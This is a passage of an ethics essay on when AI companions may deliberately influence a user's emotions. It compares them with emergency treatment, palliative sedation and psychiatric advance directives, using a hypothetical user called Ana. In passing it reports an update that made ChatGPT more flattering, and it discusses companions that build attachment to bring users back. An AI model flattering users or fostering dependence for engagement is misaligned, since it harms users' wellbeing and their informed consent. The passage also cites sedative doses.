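The expectations are harder to rely on when one system serves many users. If Ana's sister misjudges her mood, Ana tells her to stop, and her sister learns something about her. A company that makes its system slightly too soothing makes the same mistake with every user, and the effect on each may be too small for anyone to notice. The effects in the Facebook study were that small. Small acts also add up within a single relationship. Gabriel and colleagues want people's relationships with AI assistants to avoid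 "unwarranted emotional entanglement", and a user could become entangled through hundreds of kind replies, though implied consent would cover each one.

Implied consent seems to cover ordinary courtesy and sympathy in response to what the user has just said. It does not cover a plan to influence her mood from one conversation to the next if she doesn't know about the plan.

### How consent goes out of date

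Suppose Ana had signed up for a general-purpose assistant, rather than a companion, to help with work email. In the third week she asked it to soften a message to her manager and mentioned that he had humiliated her in a meeting. The assistant said that sounded painful and then fixed the email. A month later she was telling it about her panic attacks, though she had never decided to get emotional support from an AI.

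This may be a common route. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tense work email as one of its examples. It cites a representative US survey in which about 25 percent of users had turned to AI for emotional support, and company reports that such support makes up roughly 3 percent of conversations with general-purpose systems. It compares the process to a friendship between colleagues that begins with a shared task and changes when one of them says something personal.

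Their main evidence comes from a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, first reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers analysed data from 981 adults who had agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choosing. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could choose both.

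| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

In the personal group, willingness to choose AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and willingness to choose a human fell by 10.3 points. The open-ended group's situation is closest to Ana's, and its willingness to choose a human did not fall significantly more than the non-personal group's. Most people in every group still wanted to talk to humans. These figures come from answers to a survey question, so they do not show that anyone actually talked to other people less.

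The trial's other results are more mixed than the word "dependence" in the later paper's title suggests. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The researchers measured dependence by people's distress at separation from the chatbot and their sense of needing it. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence, so keeping Ana's assistant to email would not necessarily protect her. People who talked for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and people whose lives were getting worse may have talked more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one made people better or worse off.

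Even so, Ana originally agreed to get help with email, and she now receives a different kind of help. Shi and colleagues propose two notices in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*. At sign-up, the company would tell users that conversations may come to include emotional support and may reduce their preference for human company. Later, the system would notify the user when it detects that help with a task has turned into emotional support.

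The trial gives some reason to put the notice at that point, since preferences hardly moved among people who stuck to non-personal topics. Shi and colleagues don't test whether a notice would change what anyone does. It would also only inform Ana, so it would need to offer her a choice to count as consent, such as returning to the email or carrying on. The timing is difficult too. Ana might confide a complaint about her manager while asking for a redraft, and if the system flagged every such remark, she would soon dismiss the notices as she dismisses cookie banners. If it waited for a panic attack, the notice would arrive when she was least able to consider it. The best time might be the morning after the first clearly personal conversation.

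They also want regulators to limit how much a system remembers between emotionally supportive conversations, because memory builds attachment. But an assistant that forgot Ana's panic attack could not ask her about it the next day.

Consent can also lapse when the product changes. If Ana opted in to a restrained system and the company then released a much warmer one, her agreement would not obviously cover the new version. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT more flattering reached people who had not agreed to that change. Removing warmth can also hurt users. Frei and Sparzynski mention some for whom an update to a companion's personality felt like losing a friend.

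Sometimes the user asks for the change. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a participant who talked to a chatbot about her real-life romantic relationship and then wrote, "Let's date instead." Elsewhere she said that talking to an AI made her sad because she felt she had nobody else. Her request was explicit and current, but it came after the chatbot had supported her through the problem that prompted it.

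Renewed consent is therefore harder to interpret, because using an AI can change whether a person wants to keep using it. In the five-minute experiments, 70.1 percent of those who had talked to an AI chose one for next time, compared with 45.5 percent of those who had talked to a human, and the effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. Some of this is ordinary learning, because people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and a preference is not suspect merely because it came from experience. But if the company asks Ana after six months whether she is happy with the arrangement, her answer will be partly a product of the arrangement. Asking whether she still talks to her sister as often would give her something to check that answer against.

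### Consent given in distress

During a panic attack, Ana types that she will do anything to make it stop. Her distress does not invalidate the request, because it is her reason for asking, just as pain is the reason people ask for painkillers. A rule that only calm people may ask to be calmed would exclude the people who need calming.

When a user having a panic attack asks the system to do "anything" to help, her distress limits how much the system should read into her words. She wants the attack to end. She has not considered a premium plan or a new feature that tracks her heartbeat, and a company that offered either at that moment would be using her panic to sell. Her request also doesn't permit the system to tell her falsely that her doctor has confirmed she is fine. It does justify a brief intervention that is aimed at the distress and that she can stop. Lasting changes can wait until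 the next afternoon.

The system should also believe her if she says she has changed her mind. If she says the breathing exercise is making her feel trapped, her earlier request no longer authorises it, even if the system predicts that another minute would help.

### The emergency exception

Doctors may treat a patient without consent in an emergency. The details vary between jurisdictions, but generally the patient must lack the capacity to decide, serious harm must be imminent, and there must be no time to wait for her to recover or to reach somebody who can decide for her. The doctor may then do only what is immediately necessary. A surgeon who stops an unconscious patient's bleeding may not also repair an old hernia. The doctor must also respect any refusal he knows about. In 1990 Ontario's highest court upheld damages against a doctor who had given blood to an unconscious woman carrying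 a written refusal of it.

One justification is that almost anyone would agree if they could be asked. This is similar to implied consent, and it fails where there is real doubt about what the person would want.

Ana's panic attacks do not meet these conditions. They are frightening, but she can still say whether she wants help, so the system can ask her. Her elated spells are harder to judge. She may lack capacity for some financial decisions, and the harm is real, but it usually builds up over days, which leaves time to involve someone else. She also refuses to be calmed during these spells, so if she wants the system to calm her anyway, she would have to arrange it while she is well.

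Suppose Ana writes that she has swallowed a bottle of pills, and her messages become confused. The conditions for the exception plausibly hold. The system may drop whatever they were discussing, urge her to call an ambulance, and speak as steadily as it can to keep her awake and talking, even if she never agreed to have her feelings influenced. The exception would also support bringing in a human if the system has a working way to do so. None of this requires deceiving her. Telling her that help is on its way when nobody has called would be wrong and might also stop her from calling.

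The exception also depends on recognising an emergency, and a chatbot can judge only from the user's words. If one conversation in 10,000 is a true emergency, and a detector flags every one of these but also flags one in a hundred of the rest, about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. This is a reason to start with a step that does little harm if the alarm is mistaken, such as asking the user directly whether she is in danger. Drastic steps, such as alerting her family, need much stronger evidence.

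The authority ends with the emergency. When a patient wakes up, the doctor has to explain what happened and ask before treating them further. Similarly, the system should tell Ana the next day what it did and why. It may not use that one emergency as a reason to keep soothing her for the rest of the month.

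## Relieving distress: the conditions set for palliative sedation

Most distress is not an emergency, and a doctor who wants to relieve it has time to ask the patient first. Some of medicine's most detailed rules for deliberately changing a patient's state of mind concern palliative sedation. Surges, Brunsch and colleagues (2024) set out the current European rules in *Revised European Association for Palliative Care (EAPC) recommended framework on palliative sedation*. They cite an estimate that sedation precedes 10 to 18 percent of deaths among palliative care patients in Europe, with wide variation between countries and institutions.

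Palliative sedation aims to relieve refractory suffering in patients with life-limiting disease through the monitored and proportional use of medication to reduce consciousness. Suffering is refractory when clinicians cannot treat it by other means and the patient finds it intolerable. It may be physical, psychological or existential.

The researchers settled the framework's 42 statements through a Delphi procedure, in which experts rate draft statements, the organisers revise them in light of the comments, and the experts rate them again. The researchers first broke guidance from 2009 into 38 statements and reworked these with a smaller group. Of the 193 experts invited to the panel, 91 agreed to take part, 66 finished the first round and 59 finished the second. Four statements fell short of 80 percent agreement in the first round, but all 42 passed after revision. Agreement was highest,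 at 98 percent, on telling care teams to recognise that staff may become distressed, and lowest, at 83 percent, on how to sedate someone whose distress is mainly psychological or existential.

About two-thirds of those who finished were physicians, though a patients' organisation also took part. The framework is therefore good evidence of what people who look after the dying find acceptable, but weaker evidence that following it leads to better deaths. Surges and colleagues acknowledge a lack of trials and prospective studies.

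### The conditions in order

Suffering is refractory when it is both untreatable and intolerable. An e-book from the EAPC explains that clinicians judge whether it is treatable, while the patient, or someone who represents her, judges whether it is tolerable. A doctor therefore cannot overrule a patient who says her breathlessness is unbearable. Suffering still counts as treatable if there is a remedy nobody has tried, unless that remedy would take too long or have unacceptable side effects.

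The 2009 guidance called sedation a treatment of last resort. The revised version drops that phrase and asks clinicians to consider sedation carefully, because the patient will probably lose the ability to interact. It also warns against withholding sedation unwisely. The change is limited because suffering that other methods could relieve still doesn't qualify. The American Medical Association's ethics code still uses the phrase "last resort" for sedation to unconsciousness.

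The next condition is consent. If the patient can decide for herself, clinicians must discuss the aims, methods, benefits and risks with her and get her approval for the plan, although they should tell her only as much as she wants to know. If she cannot decide, they must consider any advance instructions. If there are none, they use preferences she expressed earlier or ask her representative or those close to her what she would have wanted. If there is no record of her wishes and nobody to represent her, they provide comfort in her best interests, which may include sedation. Whether to give her artificial fluids is a separate decision from consent to sedation.

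Only unanticipated emergencies are exempt from informed consent. If clinicians can foresee a massive haemorrhage, they should agree a plan with the patient beforehand. *Palliative sedation*, Swiss guidance by Beauverd, Mazzoli and colleagues, adds that when there was no time for the usual process, clinicians should complete and document it afterwards whenever possible.

Sedation should also be no deeper than necessary. Under light sedation the patient is drowsy but responds, and under deep sedation she is asleep and doesn't. Clinicians use deep sedation if light sedation has failed or clearly won't work in time, or in an emergency such as suffocation. The framework suggests a starting dose of 2.5 mg of the sedative midazolam under the skin for light sedation and 5 to 10 mg for deep sedation. Beauverd and colleagues also recommend a test dose, so that clinicians can see how the drug acts and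 the patient can find out what it is like.

Duration follows a similar rule. Intermittent sedation lasts less than 48 hours and may give the patient a break, such as at night, or cover the time until another treatment starts to work. Continuous deep sedation is an option when intermittent or light sedation has not brought enough relief. Except in emergencies at the end of life, Surges and colleagues recommend a planned interruption whenever possible, so that the patient can help reassess the situation. The Swiss guidance limits palliative sedation to patients expected to live four weeks at most, and deep sedation that will continue until death to those expected to live a week at most. Surges and colleagues set no limit on life expectancy.

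Finally, clinicians must monitor the patient, at least every 20 minutes until sedation is adequate and then at least three times a day if it is continuous. They check for signs of discomfort and measure the depth of sedation. Beauverd and colleagues warn that restlessness may trouble relatives and staff more than the patient, and that sedation is only for the patient's suffering. Clinicians can still be tempted to sedate for the sake of others. In interviews reported in *Continuous palliative sedation until death*, palliative care clinicians treated the distress of families and staff as central to the practice.

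### When lowered consciousness is the aim

Doctors often justify sedation with the doctrine of double effect, which derives from Thomas Aquinas's account of killing in self-defence. *A conscious choice* gives a standard version, in which an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible if the act itself is not bad, the person intends only the good effect, the bad effect is not the means to the good one, and the good outweighs the bad. In *Goods, causes and intentions*, Faris, Dewar and colleagues (2021) give the example of an antibiotic that treats an infection but causes an allergic reaction. The doctor knew a reaction was possible but didn't want it, and the reaction did nothing to cure the infection.

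Whether sedation fits the doctrine of double effect depends on which bad effect is meant. If it is an earlier death, the doctrine may be unnecessary, since the available studies suggest that sedation does not shorten life, although nobody has tested this in a randomised trial. If it is the loss of consciousness, the doctrine seems unable to justify sedation, because the drug relieves suffering by lowering consciousness and the European definition includes the intention to do so.

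The physician and ethicist Daniel Sulmasy concludes that palliative sedation is almost always wrong. Lee (2026) sets out his argument in *The last low whispers revisited* to rebut it. Sulmasy argues that losing consciousness is always a harm because consciousness lets dying people take part in decisions, explore what their lives have meant and teach those who will survive them. He accepts sleep and anaesthesia because they help restore a person's abilities, which sedation until death does not. He also accepts drugs that calm overexcited neurons, even when unconsciousness is very likely to follow, because the doctor intends only to calm the neurons. *Double-effect sedation* (2025) doubts that doctors' intentions are usually so narrow. Midazolam both stops seizures and sedates, and a doctor who gives it for seizures often intends to reduce consciousness too.

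Lee instead defends sedation by comparing it to amputation. A surgeon who amputates an infected leg deliberately removes it and harms the patient by doing so, but the operation is permissible because it benefits her overall and she consents to it. On Lee's view, clinicians may deliberately lower consciousness on similar terms, if that is the least harmful way to benefit the patient. This is the better defence, because it doesn't depend on an artificial description of the doctor's intention. It also makes consent more important, since the doctor can no longer say that the loss of consciousness was unintended.

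Like the surgeon, an AI companion that sets out to calm Ana intends the change it causes, so the company cannot describe that change as a side effect. Double effect might still excuse other consequences that the company foresees. Suppose some users grow attached to a companion that helps them sleep. The company may have a defence if the sleep is worth the attachment and the attachment plays no part in how the product works, but it has none if it relies on attachment to bring users back.

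Intentions are hard to check from outside. Faris and colleagues cite a study in which 39 percent of American physicians said they had sedated patients to hasten death, an aim the European framework rules out. An observer can sometimes learn more from the dose than from the stated purpose. A doctor who keeps raising the dose after the patient is comfortable probably wants something besides the patient's comfort. It would be reasonable to suspect the same of a companion that kept soothing Ana after she said she was fine and wanted to go to bed.

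### The dispute over existential suffering

Some dying patients suffer mainly from fear of death, isolation or loss of control. Clinicians call this existential suffering, though they have produced at least 56 definitions of it. The AMA's ethics code says doctors should not sedate patients to unconsciousness for it, and recommends social, psychological or spiritual support instead. The European panel permits sedation for existential suffering but sets extra conditions. Palliative care experts must first assess the patient comprehensively, and they should begin with intermittent sedation, planning to lighten it after an agreed interval.

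The panel was cautious partly because existential distress can change quickly and people may adapt to it, which makes it difficult to say that nothing else will help. The other treatments also have few side effects, so there is less reason to skip them, and a patient can be in despair long before she is close to death.

The case for allowing sedation is that if a patient's suffering is unbearable and every suitable treatment has failed, it is not clear why she should have to endure it just because it has no physical cause. Physical and psychological causes are also hard to separate. A patient who cannot breathe properly may be terrified of suffocating, and her terror may make her breathing worse. The European definition accounts for this by allowing a combination of symptoms to count as refractory.

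Opponents can reply that clinicians declare existential suffering untreatable too soon. In *Reframing sedation for existential suffering*, Correa-Morales, Mantilla-Manoslava and Julià-Torras (2026) imagine a doctor who prescribes a slow-acting painkiller, finds the patient still in pain the next day, calls the pain refractory and sedates her. Most clinicians would reject this, but Correa-Morales and colleagues think doctors do something similar with existential suffering. Because patients find it unbearable, doctors infer that it is untreatable before therapy has had time to work. To avoid leaving these patients waiting, Correa-Morales and colleagues want faster treatments such as ketamine and psilocybin considered before sedation, although most of the evidence for these comes from outside palliative care.

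*Relieving existential suffering through palliative sedation* raises the related worry that sedation could become a substitute for intensive treatment of this suffering. That is a reason to require clinicians to seriously try the alternatives, but a much weaker reason to refuse sedation to a patient for whom they have tried them all. The European position therefore seems more defensible, provided that clinicians follow its precautions.

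The worry about substitution applies directly to AI companions. Isolation is one of the AMA's examples, and a companion can make it more bearable at any hour. Talking to it might be the social support that the code recommends, or it might work more like the sedative. It is support if it leads Ana to arrange a visit to her sister, but if it only gets her through one solitary evening after another, it may remove the discomfort that would have made her call someone.

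### Testing the conditions on AI comfort

A last-resort rule would be too strict for most of what a companion does. Unlike a sedated patient, who may be unable to speak, Ana can argue with a soothing reply or close the app. The framework's own logic puts mild measures first, so it would be absurd to make her try medication and therapy before a breathing exercise.

But part of the rule still applies. If Ana has panic attacks every week, the companion should tell her that effective treatments exist, especially since chatbots have shown little average benefit for anxiety in trials. The medical rule relies on a clinician to judge what is treatable. Nobody in Ana's conversation can do that, so the companion should not present itself as the best help available.

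The patient's half of the judgement carries over well. Ana knows best how bad a panic attack feels, and a companion can ask her. PAIR tended to rate people as calmer than they felt, which is a good reason not to rely on an estimate. But in an elated spell Ana would find nothing intolerable, so the companion would need some other justification for acting.

Proportionality also applies here. The companion should do enough to make the distress bearable and then stop, even if it could go on to make her cheerful. It should try the mildest approach first, which may be to ask what is wrong. This is hard to put into practice because warmth can't be measured out like a drug. The five strengths of warmth that Kirk and colleagues built into their models come closest. A company could at least test for itself how much a gentler voice changes people's ratings of how they feel, and choose the weakest version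 that helps.

Monitoring is easier for a chatbot in one respect, because it can check on Ana every two minutes and is never called away to another patient. But these checks may show only that she has stopped complaining. It is better to ask her directly, and to ask again the next day whether the exercise helped. The company also has reasons to prefer a quiet user, much as relatives may prefer a patient who has stopped moving. Monitoring needs separate consent, just as artificial fluids need a separate decision from sedation, because Ana might want help with her breathing but no record of every attack.

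Beauverd and colleagues have a rule for unintended sedation, as when a drug given for another purpose makes a patient unconscious. Clinicians should either lower the dose so that the patient can wake, or follow the decision process they would have used for intentional sedation. This rule is also sensible for unintended emotional effects. If a company discovers that an update makes users calmer or more attached, it should undo the change or ask users whether they want it.

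The medical rules are too lenient in places for AI systems. Many patients who receive continuous sedation die within days, so nobody has to ask what a year of it would do to them. Ana may live another fifty years with the habits she forms now, so for her, how long the influence lasts matters at least as much as how strong it is on a given night.

### Matching consent to the influence

The sedation rules suggest that the stronger, longer-lasting or harder to reverse an AI system's influence is, the stronger the consent it needs. Consent is stronger when it is more specific, when the person gives it while calm and after trying out the influence, and when she has to renew it.

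| Influence | Example with Ana | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slight and brief | "That sounds exhausting" after a bad day | Implied by telling the companion about it |
| Noticeable, but over within the hour | A breathing exercise during a panic attack | A request, or a yes to an offer |
| Repeated for weeks and adjusted to her moods | A slower voice whenever she seems anxious at night | A specific opt-in while calm, after a trial, with an end date |
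| Hard to reverse, or likely to change what she wants | Months of intense warmth that could make human company less appealing | All of the above, plus regular breaks and a review with someone outside the company |

An intervention may rate differently on strength, duration and reversibility, and the most demanding of the three should decide which row applies. A slower voice has a weak effect but may be used for months. Reversibility is the easiest to misjudge, because deleting an app doesn't necessarily undo its effects. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to warmer models wanted more AI companionship afterwards, and closing a conversation does not remove that wish.

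The idea of an end date comes from the planned interruptions in sedation. After perhaps four weeks, the slower voice would switch off for a few days, and the company would then ask Ana whether she wanted it back. This is better than asking her to imagine life without the feature, because she would be comparing two recent experiences. An ordinary afternoon is a good time for the trial, which resembles the test dose.

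A company should rate its whole plan on the scale rather than each message, so a plan to send hundreds of kind replies to keep her mood up belongs in the third or fourth row.

Under the scale, the company must tell Ana more and ask at a better time, but she doesn't have to pass a harder test before she may decide for herself. This avoids a mistake that critics find in some theories of capacity, which demand more competence for riskier choices. Every extra step will still put off some people who would have benefited, so a warning like the one against withholding sedation injudiciously applies here too. For that reason the second row requires only a yes, since someone in the middle of a panic attack should not have to read a consent form.

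The outside review in the last row is the hardest to carry out. Clinicians who consider sedation are supposed to consult a team, but Ana has no such team. Her doctor or therapist could do the review if she has one, and perhaps her sister could if Ana agrees. If nobody can, a company probably should not offer this kind of influence at all.

### Emotions that fit the facts

The scale leaves out what the feeling is about. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, so philosophers call fear fitting when the thing really is dangerous. Grief is fitting when someone the person loved has died. A fitting emotion isn't always useful, as when a climber's justified terror makes her hands shake. Baseless confidence isn't fitting, but it can help someone through a job interview. An emotion can also be the right kind but the wrong strength, as when fear of a real but tiny risk keeps a person from leaving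 the house.

This may explain part of the unease about sedation for existential suffering. Pain from a tumour usually gives a dying patient no information she can still use. But her fear of death is a response to something real, and sedation removes the fear without changing what she fears. Relief may therefore take away part of her understanding of her situation, or her reason for talking to her family. That doesn't make sedation wrong, since an emotion that fits the facts can still be unbearable.

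At 3 a.m. Ana wakes with her heart racing, sure that something terrible is about to happen. She is at home, the door is locked and nobody is ill. She asks her AI companion to calm her. Because there is no danger, her fear doesn't fit her situation, and relieving it won't leave her knowing less about the world. She has asked for help, the calming exercise will be over in ten minutes, and she can stop it at any point. This case belongs in the second row of the table, and the companion should help.

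The companion has to check the facts first, because Ana is certain of the danger and it cannot see the room. A racing heart can also have a physical cause. The companion might ask whether this feels like her earlier attacks and whether anything is different, such as pain in her chest or something she has taken. If her answers are reassuring, it can lead her through slow breathing and ask every few minutes whether the fear is easing. It should stop once she says the fear is bearable. It shouldn't tell her that nothing bad will ever happen, because that belief would be unfounded too.

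If this happens every night for a month, the judgement changes, because requests that are each reasonable together amount to a regular treatment that nobody has planned. Ana may also never find out whether an attack would pass without the companion. The next afternoon would be a good time to raise that with her and to mention that she could see a doctor.

Now suppose Ana's father has died. A week later, also at 3 a.m., she writes that she cannot stop crying and wants to feel better. Her message may look much like the one from the panic attack, but her grief fits her situation. It keeps her attention on what she has lost, and it may lead her to call her sister, look through his letters or decide what to say at the funeral. A companion that turned every such night into a pleasant chat could make her feel better, but she might then think less about her loss and be less likely to do these things.

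It would still be wrong to refuse her. Her father will still be dead in ten years, and nobody thinks she ought to grieve at full strength until then. Her grief can therefore fit the loss without her feeling it at every moment, and she may want a break from it for the same reason that a patient is sedated overnight and wakes in the morning. Even Sulmasy makes an exception for patients whose symptoms have so taken over their consciousness that they can no longer enjoy any of the goods that consciousness makes possible. Ana could reach a similar point after five nights without sleep. She would be too exhausted to remember her father properly, let alone speak at his funeral, and helping her sleep would let her do some of what grief is for.

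The companion can therefore ask what she wants relief from. If she wants to sleep, it can help her settle much as it would during a panic attack. If she wants company, it can let her talk about her father without trying to change her sadness. If she wants an hour without thinking about him, it can help her with that too, since she is an adult and the grief is hers. It should be slower to agree if she asks it to keep her cheerful for the rest of the month. That is a much larger request, made at 3 a.m. a week after his death, so under the scale it has to wait for a calmer time.

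Whether distress fits its cause matters most when Ana has not asked for relief. Suppose she turned on the slower voice months ago for anxiety at night. After the funeral she writes to the companion about her father, and the system detects distress and starts to slow its voice. She was calm when she opted in, and her consent was specific, but it was for fears that had no basis. The companion should ask whether she wants to be calmed before it applies that consent to her grief.

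## Instructions given in advance

Ana's slower voice caused trouble after the funeral because she had turned it on without saying when it should not apply. She could write down those exceptions while she is well. This would be a prior authorization, which is permission given now for something to happen later if stated conditions hold. The trigger is the sign or event that puts it into effect. Psychiatry has long experience with such instructions, because many patients know from earlier episodes what is likely to happen to them and what helped last time.

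### How a psychiatric advance directive works

A psychiatric advance directive is valid only if the person has decision-making capacity when she makes it. She can use it to accept or refuse particular drugs, give non-medical instructions, and name a proxy to decide for her when she can't. Many directives also list early signs of relapse and ways of coping that have worked before.

*Psychiatric Advance Directives and Artificial Intelligence* (Mouchabac, Adrien and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes four types of directive, which differ mainly in who helps the patient write them. She writes the classic directive without any caregiver. For a simplified one, a trained helper interviews her and she chooses among options. In a version based on cognitive therapy, she and a staff member review previous crises and look for alternatives to what happened. She negotiates a joint crisis plan with her care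 team, with help from a third person such as a relative or lawyer. A joint plan has the considerable advantage that the people who will have to follow it have already agreed to it, though she may have to give up some of what she wanted in return for their agreement.

The directive has no effect while she can still decide for herself, so clinicians should ask her first, even in hospital. It takes effect when they judge that she lacks capacity for the decision at hand. The proxy can then help with questions the document doesn't answer.

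Advance instructions can only be followed if somebody knows that the document exists. In a French trial of directives, a psychiatrist or other health worker kept the paper copy, and the hospital learned of it from the patient, her family or a carer who knew. The document also goes out of date as the available drugs change and people change their minds. In England and Wales, a person may alter or withdraw an advance refusal of treatment whenever she has capacity. It is much less clear how to treat a change of mind after she has lost capacity.

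### The law in England and Wales

The Mental Health Act 2025, which became law on 18 December 2025, calls these documents "advance choice documents". Section 44 defines one as a written statement of a person's "decisions, wishes or feelings" about matters that may arise if she later faces psychiatric admission, detention or in-patient treatment. She must have capacity when she makes the statement, and it applies if she lacks capacity on the matter when it arises. NHS England and the boards that plan local health services will have to provide information about these documents and help people write them, including through a conversation with a suitably qualified person. They must take account of the particular benefits of writing one in the 12 months after leaving hospital. Local Health Boards in Wales will have similar duties.

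The document will not bind clinicians. NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, says clinicians will have to "have regard" to it and give a reason if they don't follow it. The Act gives formal refusals of treatment more force. To give a detained patient medicine that she has validly refused in advance, clinicians will generally need a certificate from an independent doctor and a compelling reason. A reason is compelling if no suitable alternative exists or if she has ruled out every alternative too. In practice, she will have a good chance of avoiding a drug she hates, but not of avoiding medication altogether.

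None of this is in force yet. A few sections of the Act started in February 2026, and the *Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* started two more in April, but not section 44. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources* gives no date for the remaining changes. A minister told Parliament in April that the priority for 2026 was to update the code of practice, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026). Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells practitioners to expect no substantial changes before 2027 and to keep working under the 1983 Act until then. People can write down their wishes in the meantime, but an advance refusal of medicine generally does not bind clinicians treating a detained patient.

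Even after section 44 comes into force, it will cover only hospital care, so written instructions to an AI companion would have no legal standing under it.

### The French trial

The best evidence that directives help comes from *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland, Loubière and colleagues, 2022), a trial of 394 adults at seven French mental health facilities. All had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, had been compulsorily admitted in the past year, and had the capacity to consent. The researchers randomly assigned 196 to receive a directive form and an offer of help from a peer worker, a person with experience of mental illness trained to help people complete the form and share it with relatives and psychiatrists. The other 198 received their usual care.

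Over the next 12 months, 27.0 percent of the directive group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9 percent of the control group. That is about one fewer person admitted compulsorily for every eight who received the offer. The directive group also reported somewhat fewer symptoms, more empowerment (a sense of control over their lives) and better recovery, which in psychiatry includes hope and purpose as well as relief from symptoms.

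There was no significant difference in the overall rate of psychiatric admissions, in quality of life, or in patients' relationship with their clinicians. People seem to have gone to hospital about as often, but more of them went willingly. That is a success for a tool meant to reduce coercion, though it gives little reason to think that writing a directive prevents episodes.

The trial can't show what produced the benefit, because the directive group got both a document and a sympathetic person. Desvignes, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Peer workers as facilitators of psychiatric advance directives*, examined the peer workers' role in the same trial. Among 118 participants who had completed a directive, the 84 who did so with a peer worker scored 4.8 points higher on a recovery questionnaire than the rest. Participants were not randomly assigned to have this help, so those who took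 it up may have been more hopeful to begin with. An American trial that Desvignes and colleagues cite compared peer workers with clinicians as helpers and found no significant difference.

At most 84 of the 196 people in the directive group are known to have finished a directive with a peer worker, yet compulsory admissions fell across the whole group. Either the finished directives were very effective, or talking about past crises helped even when it didn't lead to a directive. The second explanation is plausible because participants said in interviews that they trusted the peer workers, most of whom had been involuntarily admitted themselves, and worked through bad experiences of psychiatric care with them. The help took between two and eight hours, most often two sessions of two hours.

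An app could quickly copy the form, but the four hours with somebody who has been through it would be harder to reproduce. A company that offered Ana a template at sign-up could not cite the French results as evidence that the template works.

### Adding AI to a directive

Mouchabac and colleagues, all clinicians or clinical researchers, ask where AI could fit into this process. They discuss software that supports decisions in a clinic, but their questions also apply quite well to AI companions.

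Some of the data an AI system might use is public, some is semi-public, such as social media posts and medical records, and some is private, such as email and browsing history. The most useful data in psychiatry is often the most private, so one proposal is to let the patient choose which symptoms the system tracks and who sees the results. It would also let her decide which kinds of judgement to leave to people.

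AI could suggest a template when a patient drafts an advance directive, keep the directive up to date as circumstances change, or help clinicians with a hard decision, for instance when there is a new treatment the patient never considered.

Keeping the directive up to date is the most ambitious of these, and it carries a risk that Mouchabac and colleagues describe. A directive records what somebody wanted when she wrote it, so there is already a gap between the document and her present wishes. An AI system that infers what she would want now may narrow that gap, but it opens another between what she wants and what it infers. The inference might also influence the clinician deciding whether she can still speak for herself. If the clinician wrongly concludes that she can't, nobody will ask her what she wants, and the mistaken inference will go uncorrected.

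They reject letting AI decide in place of the patient, the clinician or the trusted person. They are also wary of making it a fourth party with legal responsibilities, since the people who build and use it might then feel less responsible. They prefer that AI assist each of the three. They recommend that a professional always validate what the system proposes, that patients choose whether and how to use AI and understand how it works, and that a committee audit its successes and failures.

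The framework isn't entirely consistent about validation by a professional, because at one point it would let the AI decide whether the situation a directive was written for has arrived, and modify the directive if necessary. The problem is worse in Ana's case because no professional is in the conversation. Her companion would detect the sign, interpret her instructions and carry them out, and only the company that built it would check what it did.

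### The trigger

A hospital directive has a fairly reliable trigger, since a clinician examines the patient and decides whether she has the capacity to make her own decisions. Ana can activate her instructions for panic attacks by typing an agreed phrase. This is an even better trigger, because she knows when she is panicking and a false alarm leads only to a few minutes of slow breathing.

That won't work for the elated spells. *Circadian rhythm parameters differentiate euthymic, manic and depressive mood states* (2025) reports that mood diaries often become less reliable as patients lose insight into their illness, especially during mania. This is one reason researchers have turned to phones and wearables. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, a 2026 systematic review, describes a study in which unusual patterns of movement, combined with other data, could signal a relapse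 up to 72 hours ahead.

*Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder* (Lipschitz, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how well data from an ordinary Fitbit can be used to detect episodes of depression and mania. The study analysed data from 54 adults with bipolar disorder who wore a Fitbit for nine months. Every two weeks they filled in short questionnaires about depression and mania, and a score above the usual clinical cutoff counted as a probable episode. The researchers trained a model on sleep, movement and heart rate from the earlier part of each person's record, then tested it on the later part.

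| | Sensitivity (share of episodes detected) | Specificity (share of other periods correctly left alone) |
|---|---|---|
| Mania or hypomania (a milder form) | 80.0% | 90.1% |
| Depression | 71.2% | 85.6% |

These are good results for a device that people wear anyway, but only 12 of the model's 26 alarms for mania (46 percent) were right. The test covered 156 two-week periods, of which only 15 contained an episode. The model caught 12 of those 15 and raised 14 false alarms in the other 141.

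The paper's headline figure for mania is 89.1 percent accuracy, and Lipschitz and colleagues write that a clinician who knew of "an 89% likelihood" of a manic episode should certainly contact the patient. That misreads the number. Accuracy counts every period the model classified correctly, including those without mania. A model that never raised an alarm would have been right in 141 of 156 periods, or 90.4 percent, while missing every manic episode. When the actual model raised an alarm, the likelihood of a manic episode was a little under half. Contacting the patient may still be sensible at those odds, but the clinician would be acting on a much lower likelihood than the one they describe.

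The model has other limits that matter for a companion. It classifies a fortnight using data from that same fortnight, so Ana could have spent a lot of money before the fortnight ended. The questionnaires that define an episode are self-reports, which are least reliable in mania. The model also had months of each person's earlier data. Ana has a spell every year or two, so she might wear the device for nine months without it recording one.

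### Why most alarms would be false

Elated spells are more common than emergencies such as an overdose, but false alarms would still outnumber correct ones. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 85 percent and a specificity of 85 percent, and Ana is in an elated spell in 5 percent of weeks, or about five weeks in every two years. Over 2,000 weeks, which is longer than she will use any app but keeps the numbers whole, the detector would do this:

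| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
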